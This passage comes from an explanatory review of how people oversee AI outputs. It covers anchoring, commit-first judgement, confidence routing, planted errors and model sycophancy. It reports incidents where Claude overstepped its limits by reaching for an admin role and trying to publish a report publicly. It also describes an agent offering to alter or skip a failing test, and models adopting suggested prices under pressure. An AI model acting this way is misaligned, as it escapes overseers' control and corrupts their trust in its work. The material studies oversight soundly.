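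Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group), so the extra benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking appeared only in the more demanding part of the task.

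### A better first judgement, but a similar final decision

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of order more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The officials confirm or change the software's assessment without first recording their own, and reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

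Participants read fictional criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. Half the participants gave their own judgement before confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, and the other half did these steps in the reverse order.

In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases each, one of which the AI got wrong. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Seeing the wrong assessment clearly did harm, but the first group hadn't yet seen it when they gave these verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show that judging first protects the final decision.

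The accuracy of the people who had judged first fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the AI's assessment. The other group scored 34% at the same step, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be chance. A second experiment, in which 260 people each judged nine cases, had similar results. People's own judgements were again more accurate before they saw the AI's errors, but afterwards 31% of those who had judged first were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

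Few people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong verdict (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, so another 32 of the 74 must have settled on "medium". The AI's error made many people unsure but didn't persuade them. In real oversight, that uncertainty would be useful if it led to a second check, but harmful if it replaced a correct verdict.

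### Rejecting correct advice too

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested experts on their own kind of work, which neither of these studies did. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, while the other eight had to record a provisional reading before they could reveal the assessment.

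Radiologists' final readings matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's reading from the start and on 89% when they committed to their own first. Both figures are high partly because most dogs have few of the 33 findings, which makes it easy to agree that a finding is absent. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, and those who had committed first did so 65% of the time.

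Fogliato and colleagues used the AI's flags to detect anchoring more precisely. The system flagged a finding whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that level had similar evidence behind them. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 percentage points. Those who committed first marked 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points. This suggests that committing first roughly halved the flag's influence.

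Order mattered less for flagged findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists marked these at nearly the same rate in both groups (67% and 65%), while the rates for less critical findings were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who did this analysis only after seeing the main results, suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings.

Committing first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree on the correct answer, radiologists who committed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who committed first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% for those who committed first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%.

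### Does final accuracy improve?

In a more recent trial using a language model, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two groups, both of which worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the outset. The other group first wrote their own answers using ordinary medical references, then received the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

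Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' final scores ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of starting with the AI. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its summary.

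On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who started with the AI did 8.9% better than those who answered first. The difference was statistically significant, but this was one of several secondary outcomes, so it needs confirmation. Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it didn't always do so, and its second opinion may sometimes have echoed the physician's.

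In the table, the figure on the left of each arrow is for people who saw the AI's answer from the start, and the figure on the right is for people who had to think or answer first.

| Study | Agreed with the AI | Accepted its wrong answers | Rejected its correct answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, all forcing designs | Not reported | 64% → 48% | About 28% → 33% (calculated) | 56% → 57% |
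| Fogliato and colleagues | 91% → 89% | 38% → 34% (clearest findings) | 4% → 6% (clearest findings) | 91% → 90% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Not reported | 20% → 14% | Not reported | 34% → 43% (AI's wrong case only) |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Not reported | 24% → 21% (at least one of three) | Not reported | 30% → 31% (right on all three wrong cases) |
| Everett and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 85% → 82% |

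The researchers reported statistical significance for only two of these changes, the fall in wrong answers accepted from 64% to 48% and the fall in agreement from 91% to 89%. The share of wrong answers accepted fell in every case, but no study found a significant rise in final accuracy. Older experiments on criminal risk also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen's 2019 study found a marginal gain from asking people to predict first, and that Fogliato's own 2021 experiment found no difference.

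The radiologists' results show why accuracy may not improve. If an AI is right about 940 of 1,000 findings, people who reject an extra 2% of its correct answers lose about 19, while catching an extra 4% of its 60 errors gains only 2 or 3. At those rates, people who commit first would lose about eight correct answers for each extra error they caught. Committing first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The underlying differences are small and uncertain, so the ratio is only illustrative. But the same arithmetic applies to any accurate AI, because people have far more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch a wrong one.

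### When the first answer becomes an anchor

The main objection to committing first is that it replaces one anchor with another. A reviewer who has recorded a score of 8 may adjust too little from it when she sees the AI's 5. Adopting the AI's score would also mean admitting a mistake on the record. And she knows her own reasons better than the AI's, so she may discount its advice even when it is more reliable than she is.

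Fogliato and colleagues cite research on other reasons why people resist changing a decision. People may not want to waste the effort they put into an answer, and they may look for evidence that they were right. One study found that people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking with it, even when the reversal led to a better result. Reopening a finished task also takes effort.

Their own experiment is the strongest evidence of entrenchment. The eight radiologists who committed first changed only 70 of 10,560 readings after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised about 5% of the readings on which they had initially disagreed with it, which implies that they had disagreed on about 12% of all readings. If the radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start would otherwise have disagreed with it equally often, seeing it removed roughly a quarter of their disagreements.

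The radiologists probably kept too many of their first answers. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. Based on the overall accuracy figures, the AI was right in about two thirds of those disagreements. That share is approximate because the researchers took the majority vote of other radiologists as the correct answer, and those radiologists often disagreed about these difficult images.

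The radiologists who committed first also seemed less troubled by disagreement. When they marked a finding the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask for a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's assessment from the start. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates are uncertain because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, committing first could weaken a safeguard that depends on overseers referring doubtful cases to someone else.

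*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements and also found evidence that people are reluctant to switch. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. The figures include no comparison with people who saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show that recording an answer caused the reluctance. The researchers also had to estimate some of the switching, because the same people had judged the same cases with and without the AI in only five of the datasets.

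However, people don't always keep their first answers. Many participants in the courtroom experiments abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's error, and the analysts who worked with Claude Code switched in 60% of disagreements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the physicians in the group that answered first didn't ask the AI any further questions, but all 14 changed something after reading its analysis.

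The results may depend on what happened if people did nothing. The radiologists' first readings stood unless they changed them. In the courtroom task, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, and confirming took one click. Everett and colleagues required physicians to revise or keep their answers. None of these experiments varied the default separately, but an organisation could avoid favouring either the overseer's first answer or the AI's by leaving the final answer blank until the overseer fills it in.

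*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a mistaken first estimate.

### Recording a probability

Asking for a probability instead of a verdict might reduce entrenchment. A reviewer who has called a summary "inaccurate" has to reverse herself to agree with an AI that judged it accurate. If she has written that the summary is 60% likely to be inaccurate, she can move to 45% or 30% without treating her first answer as a blunder.

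Giving a probability also lets her work out how much to change her view. Suppose the AI judges 90% of summaries correctly, its errors are independent of hers, and it judges this summary accurate. If she was 60% sure that the summary was inaccurate, the odds that the AI is right are (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1), or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If she was 95% sure, the probability is only 32%, as it was for the familiar summaries. She should switch in the first case and keep her answer in the second. Her organisation could do this calculation for her, so that she never had to change her mind, but the result would be only as reliable as her probabilities and the AI's accuracy figure.

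There is little direct evidence that recording a probability makes people more willing to revise. The veterinary radiologists gave a likelihood as well as a verdict for every finding, and still revised very few. But about three quarters of their likelihoods were 0%, the default setting, so perhaps many radiologists never considered the number. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did change their probabilities, but they became more confident even when GPT-4 was wrong. To test the idea, researchers would have to randomly assign people to record either a verdict or a probability, then compare how the two groups responded to right and wrong advice.

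### Letting someone else decide

Another way to avoid entrenchment is to give the final decision to someone other than the person who answered first. Agudo and colleagues recommend that an independent person or committee settle disagreements between the overseer and the AI. Berger and colleagues tested a version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree, on their ten datasets. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

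| When the first person and the AI disagreed | First person decided after seeing the AI's answer | Second person decided without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer matched it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

Using a second person raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on average compared with letting the first person decide, but lowered it by about 12 points on the cases the AI got wrong. The overall gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, as the AI was right in 77% of cases.

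Adjudication therefore answers the objection about entrenchment, but it can let more of the AI's errors through when the second person makes the same errors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes the same limit on arbitration in eye screening. An organisation that mainly fears missed errors might do better to keep the first person's objection open than to let another person overrule it.

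Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. In the datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third of people raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points over ordinary AI advice, depending on how good the first person was, while one from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Disagreements arose in 22% to 49% of cases, so using the best people only for those cases would save much of their time. As in the earlier study of this method, nobody actually worked as a tiebreaker, and people who knew a case was disputed might behave differently.

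Reviewers who see an AI's answer first don't necessarily defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Some first readings came from an AI and others from radiologists. The reviewers' odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the first reading came from the AI, and the AI's first readings had been less accurate than the radiologists'.

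### A commit-first test on AI auditors

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) also tested a commit-first step, on language models that check computer code for security flaws. Liu and Gao gave the models notes from a program that analyses code, some of them deliberately false. In the commit-first version, a model judged the code without the notes, then reconsidered with them. With a full set of true notes, this raised accuracy by 5 percentage points (p = 0.023), and no other strategy they tried made true notes measurably useful. The step did little against notes that falsely said a safety check was present. Accuracy with those notes also rose by 5 points, but from only 59%, while checking each note against the code in a separate step raised it to 72%. Liu and Gao tested the commit-first step only on the data they used to develop their methods, not in their final test on new code.

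## What helps when the AI's answer cannot be hidden?

An overseer often can't form her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because the answer is already in the file or she read it before anyone asked her to check it. Sometimes the AI's output is the thing she has to judge, such as a report or a proposed command. Her organisation can still choose what she sees alongside the output, what she has to write down, and which items she reviews.

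### Evidence without a verdict

When an AI checks facts, an organisation can show reviewers the sources it found and withhold the conclusion it drew from them. Suppose a summary of an article says that a trial enrolled 240 patients. The reviewer sees the sentence from the article that gives the number as 204, but not the AI's verdict of "inaccurate". She has to compare the numbers herself, with no verdict to anchor on.

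*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The study's AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs giving that verdict as its confidence.

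They then compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

People who saw the search results and quoted evidence correctly judged 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. On the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% and 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better still when the AI was right (84% to 86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve. Search results alone made no difference, which suggests that the AI helped by picking out the relevant passages.

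An AI that reaches the wrong conclusion could still pick quotations that support it. This did no measurable harm here, but the AI often gave different answers about these sentences from one run to the next, so its quotations may have supported both answers. When an AI is confidently wrong, its quotations may all support the wrong answer.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than they were with no help.

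### Routing by confidence

An organisation can also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people judge. It accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold, and sends the remaining cases to people, who need not see the answer. The effect on accuracy is:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

In the Google DeepMind study, the 280 uncertain sentences were 14.6% of the total. A majority vote among unaided people was right on 71.3% of them, 10.8 points better than the AI. Routing these sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When a later group saw the quoted evidence, their majority votes raised it to 91.3%. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, however, so practice may explain some of that gain. The researchers also chose the threshold using the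 same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably made routing look better than it would on new ones.

The main weakness of routing is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published percentages, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. The 280 sentences that people judged included 111 of these errors, but nobody checked the other 125, which were more than half. An organisation that routes cases this way also needs people to check a random sample of the confident answers.

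Two follow-up studies had less success with routing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference their study was too small to confirm. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

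In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement but could not exploit it. Their 3,957 items included judgements of whether an AI was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, picking the right answer whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people and the AI.

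### Writing the criteria first

Both methods so far rely on the AI to find the evidence or to estimate its own uncertainty. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) has people decide what a good answer must contain and limits the AI to looking for it.

Dietz argues that people asked to verify an AI's proposals end up rubber-stamping them, because they see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion and tend to believe it under time pressure. If an organisation then uses their approvals to train or calibrate an AI judge, the errors compound. Her evidence includes the courtroom experiments by Agudo and colleagues, although many participants became unsure after seeing the AI's error instead of agreeing with it.

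She doesn't recommend leaving people to score answers alone either. A single score for a long answer is hard to produce and hard to interpret, and people's standards drift as they work. Her procedure has five steps:

1. An expert reads several AI systems' answers to the same question, in random order and without the systems' names. She highlights the information that matters or describes it in a note.
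2. She marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The AI rewrites each item as a question, which she can edit. It may not add items of its own.
4. The AI looks for each item in every answer, grades how well the answer covers it and quotes the passages it found.
5. The expert rewrites items that match too much or too little, then checks whether the resulting scores make sense.

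The reviewer of medical summaries might require the dose and the number of patients, prefer summaries that name the main side effect, and penalise any that present a correlation as a cause. The AI would report which of these items it found and where, and her list would determine the score. If a summary left out the side effect, the report would list that item as not found.

Dietz describes a prototype but reports no user study, so its effect on anchoring is unknown. Experts read AI answers while they write the criteria, and those answers could shape their idea of what matters. If every answer leaves out a point, the experts might leave it out of their criteria too. A reviewer checking a summary could reduce this risk by writing her criteria from the original article.

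The last step risks confirmation bias, because an expert can adjust the weights until the ranking fits her first impression. The procedure also takes expert time. This is worthwhile when one list can score many answers to the same question, but for a single summary the procedure may take as long as an ordinary review.

### Advice from more than one AI

If an overseer has to see one AI's answer, a second AI that disagrees might prompt her to think again. *More Isn't Always Better*, the experiment used earlier to illustrate the judge-advisor design, tested panels of one, three or five AIs on 260 people. Each person judged 50 profiles, predicting someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

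People made better decisions with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The results for three AIs show that people's responses depended on whether the panel agreed.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a 2–1 majority |
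|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to accept a correct majority answer. In judgements about income, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 46% when it was split.

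Some of the pull of a unanimous panel is reasonable, because agreement is evidence. People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. If everyone's errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous panel was right against a person would be:

(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.36/0.64) = 7.1, a probability of 88%

For a 2–1 majority, the dissenting AI cancels out one of the other two, and the probability falls to 57%. But the AIs all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were not independent. On income, the published averages imply that a unanimous panel that contradicted a participant was right at most 73% of the time. Some participants told the researchers that repeated opinions had felt like pressure, or that the majority "seemed more correct". They had less reason to defer to the AIs than the number in agreement suggested.

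When one of five AIs disagreed with the others, the rate at which people switched their answers fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. A 3–2 split lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy. An organisation that adds AIs until they disagree may therefore confuse its overseers.

A person's second opinion may be worth more than another AI's. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that always showing a second opinion, whether from a person or an AI, reduced over-reliance on the original AI's answer but increased under-reliance. Letting people decide when to ask for another person's opinion avoided this increase in some cases.

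Several answers from the same AI are a poor substitute for an independent opinion. Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. On questions the model got wrong alone, people's accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. The researchers caution that the comparison is observational, so the candidates may not explain the whole difference. When the model's top answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, people rarely chose the right one. On a test of detecting an AI's lies, they did so 11% of the time.

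### Considering the opposite

Selective accessibility leaves a person with many reasons why the AI could be right and few why it could be wrong. Asking her for the best case against the AI's answer should correct this imbalance. The reviewer who sees the AI's score of 5 would have to write down why 5 might be wrong before giving her own score.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested whether listing arguments against a suggested figure reduces anchoring. An experimenter showed 60 car mechanics and dealers a ten-year-old Opel, told each of them that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Half of the participants had to list arguments against the experimenter's figure before giving their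 own, and that figure influenced their estimates less.

Listing reasons against the anchor seems to work better than a general warning. Mussweiler and colleagues cite research in which telling people about anchoring, and even which direction it would bias them, made no difference. They also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people estimated a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election after comparing it with digits from their social security number. The anchor had no effect on people who listed reasons against it, but it still affected those who listed reasons for it.

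Neither experiment involved AI advice. The experimenter deliberately chose two wrong figures for the car, so moving away from them improved the estimate. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer will argue against a correct answer in nine cases out of ten, and she may wrongly reject some of those answers. An organisation could limit the exercise to cases where accepting an error would do serious harm, or ask for arguments for both answers.

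The AI can also argue against its own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing users explanations of why an AI's answer might be wrong only when they reported high trust in the AI, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose in almost all settings. Limiting the explanations to times of high trust saves the overseer effort and avoids adding doubt when she is already sceptical, but the method depends on the AI being able to find the weak points in its own answer.

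Mentioning an alternative answer isn't enough to stop people relying on an AI too much. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people relied too much on the AI about as often when it explained why its answer was better than another one as when it gave an ordinary one-sided explanation. Answering before they saw the AI's answer didn't help either, perhaps because the AI then told them why their own choice was worse.

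### Planted errors

Whichever procedure an organisation uses, it needs to know whether its overseers still catch mistakes. It can slip items with known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they notice. If they catch 70% of the planted errors and the AI makes 100 similar mistakes of its own, about 30 will get through. A precise estimate needs many planted items, because catching 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Catching 140 out of 200 narrows the range to between 63% and 76%.

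Rastogi and colleagues planted errors this way by reversing some of their AI's predictions, choosing cases that participants knew enough to judge for themselves.

However, an organisation that planted only obvious errors would badly overestimate how well its reviewers catch the AI's real errors. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught far more misspelt or invented figures than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, but an organisation knows only about the real errors that someone has already found.

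Researchers who pay people for online tasks use a simpler version, the attention check. *More Isn't Always Better* included three questions that told participants which option to select. It excluded 17 of 365 people based on these questions, completion times and signs of mechanical answering. Such checks identify people who aren't reading, but someone can pass them all and still accept a plausible mistake by the AI.

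Planted errors might also keep overseers alert, because they make checking worthwhile more often. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 items, and a reviewer earns 50 cents for each one she corrects. Checking an item is worth half a cent on average. If her organisation adds 40 items with planted errors and pays for those too, 50 of the 1,040 items contain an error, and checking each one is worth about 2.4 cents. Rastogi and colleagues planted errors to measure anchoring, not to reduce it, so their experiment doesn't show whether planted errors keep overseers alert.

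Overseers who expect planted errors may also start rejecting correct answers. The organisation should therefore include answers it knows to be correct and count how many the overseers reject. It also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the results.

### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | What it needs | Which error it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Sources that the overseer can compare with the claim | Rejecting correct claims or accepting false ones for lack of evidence, without the over-reliance that a verdict can cause | Reading time, with little benefit once people are practised |
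| Routing by confidence | Confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and people who do better on the uncertain cases | The AI's errors when it is unsure | Human judgements on every uncertain case, and no check on confident errors |
| Criteria first | An expert who knows what a good answer contains | Anchoring on the AI's score, and missed omissions (neither yet tested) | Expert time to write and revise the list |
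| More than one AI | AIs that make different mistakes | Following a wrong answer, if another AI dissents | More reading, more rejection of correct advice, and pressure to conform when all the AIs agree |
| Considering the opposite | Enough knowledge to argue against the answer | Anchoring on a wrong answer | Writing time, and possibly some correct answers |
| Planted errors | Realistic errors with known corrections, and a way to remove them | None directly, but it measures missed errors and may reduce inattention | Extra items to review, and possibly more rejection of correct answers |

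## Where does independent-first judgement break down in interactive oversight?

A reviewer who scores summaries can record her own score before seeing the AI's because the items are separate and the question stays the same. A session with a chatbot or an agent is harder to divide into separate judgements. The user changes her request in response to drafts as they appear, and she often learns about a choice only after the agent has made it.

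### Judging the problem before the product

An overseer can't judge a piece of code, a plan or a report before she sees it, but she can write down beforehand what it has to do, what it must not do and what a correct result would look like.

Suppose a reviewer wants an agent to write a program that removes duplicate patient records from a trial's data. Before the agent starts, she takes 12 records and works out by hand that they belong to 9 different patients. If the program leaves 8 records, she knows it is wrong without reading any code. If she had seen the program's result first, 8 might have looked about right.

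People seem more willing to reject a plan than a single action. According to a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted. However, users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and most single actions are harmless, so the gap doesn't show that users catch more errors in plans.

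A standard written in advance covers only the faults that the overseer could foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes two incidents inside the company, both of which an automated check stopped. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anyone who compared the action with the request could have seen the mismatch. In the other, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which few people would have thought to forbid. The overseer therefore has to review the work twice, once against her own standard and once for faults it doesn't cover.

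### When the AI frames the question

Suppose an agent is writing a program and a test fails. The agent asks its overseer whether to change the result the test expects or skip the test. The overseer can record her choice before the agent recommends one, but she is still choosing from the agent's list, which leaves out fixing the program.

The agent also influences which decisions reach her. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

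The best protection is for the person to write down the question before she opens the conversation, along with the options she can think of and how she would choose between them. She can then ask the AI what she has missed, so she still benefits from its knowledge. An experienced analyst could have done this in the farming study, where all four choices of method were standard. Someone new to a field may not be able to list any options and would need a colleague's list. None of the experiments described so far tested whether a list made in advance protects people from the AI's framing.

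### Holding a view against a fluent reply

People may abandon a view even after recording it. In the farming study, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of disagreements, while the veterinary radiologists who committed first changed very few of their readings. One possible reason is that the radiologists saw a fixed assessment, whereas an agent can answer every objection.

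If each AI reply has a 25% chance of persuading someone to give up her view, she still holds it 75% of the time after one reply but only 32% after four (0.75⁴). If the AI is as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right, she loses her correct views as fast as her mistaken ones.

An organisation can limit the damage by acting on the reviewer's first judgement as well as the final one. It can have a second person examine any decision where the reviewer initially disagreed with the AI, even if the reviewer later came to agree. It also helps if the reviewer records what changed their mind. If the reason was a fact, such as a column of data in the wrong unit, the second person can check it quickly. If the reviewer wrote only that the AI's method seemed more robust, the second person knows that the decision still needs a thorough check.

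### When the person speaks first

The person can also influence the AI, because models can be sycophantic, shifting towards the user's view. Training on people's ratings can cause this. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured how much a suggested price changed the recommendations of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model a description of a cotton garment, including its costs and the prices of competing products, and asked for a selling price. In some runs, the request mentioned a price that someone else had suggested. In others, the model gave its own price first, and the researchers then asked whether it was sure and told it the suggested price.

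The table shows how often each model adopted exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price | Claude, told beforehand | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, told beforehand | GPT, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% below the model's usual price | 2.9% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% below | 23.2% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| 20% above | 14.8% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| 55% above | 0.1% | 63.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
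| $160, far too high for the product | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one conversation, Claude recommended pricing a garment at $48 and called this a competitive launch price. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that price and repositioned the garment as luxury to justify it. A person who read only the final answer would have seen a confident argument for $160, with no sign that the number came from the intern.

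It is sensible to move somewhat towards a suggested price, because another person's estimate is evidence and the garment has no single correct price. But a sensible adviser would often settle between their own price and the suggested one, and would give an intern's suggestion less weight than a consulting firm's. When the suggestion was 20% above Claude's usual price, Claude adopted it outright after 95% of challenges that cited an intern and almost 100% of those that cited McKinsey.

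GPT-5.4 Mini looks much more independent in the table, partly because the table counts only exact matches. When it was given a price 20% above its usual one before answering, 85% of its answers were within $2 of that price. Mentioning a price at the start may have influenced this model more than challenging its answer later. Every challenge included a price, so the experiment didn't test the effect of asking only "Are you sure?", and larger models may behave differently.

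Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which found that models were overconfident in their first answers and resisted revising them, but gave too much weight to contrary advice once someone challenged them. A 2026 study by Ben Natan and Tsur found that models yield more readily to whichever opposing view appears last in the conversation.

Sycophancy makes the AI's agreement nearly useless as evidence. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was right 80% of the time and an independent AI that was right 90% of the time had the correct answer in 97% of the cases where they agreed. Now suppose the AI is shown her answer first and switches to it in 97% of the cases where it would have disagreed, roughly as Claude did for moderately high prices. It will then agree with her almost every time, whether she is right or wrong. Their shared answer will be right only about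 80% of the time, about as often as her answer alone, though she may feel much surer of it.

Parallel blind elicitation records both the overseer's and the AI's positions before the exchange. Recording only the overseer's position would show whether the AI had changed her mind, but not whether she had changed the AI's.

### When an independent answer is mostly noise

An independent judgement is useful only if the person making it has some skill at the task. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer answers the same questions without seeing its answers. If their errors are independent, her disagreements with the AI identify its mistakes as follows.

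| Reviewer's accuracy alone | Disagreements | AI errors among them, out of 10 | AI errors in a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 65% | 38 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 55% | 46 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

If her accuracy is 80%, her disagreements are a good guide to where the AI went wrong. If it is 55%, the average before the conversation in one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, an organisation could do nearly as well by checking 46 answers at random.

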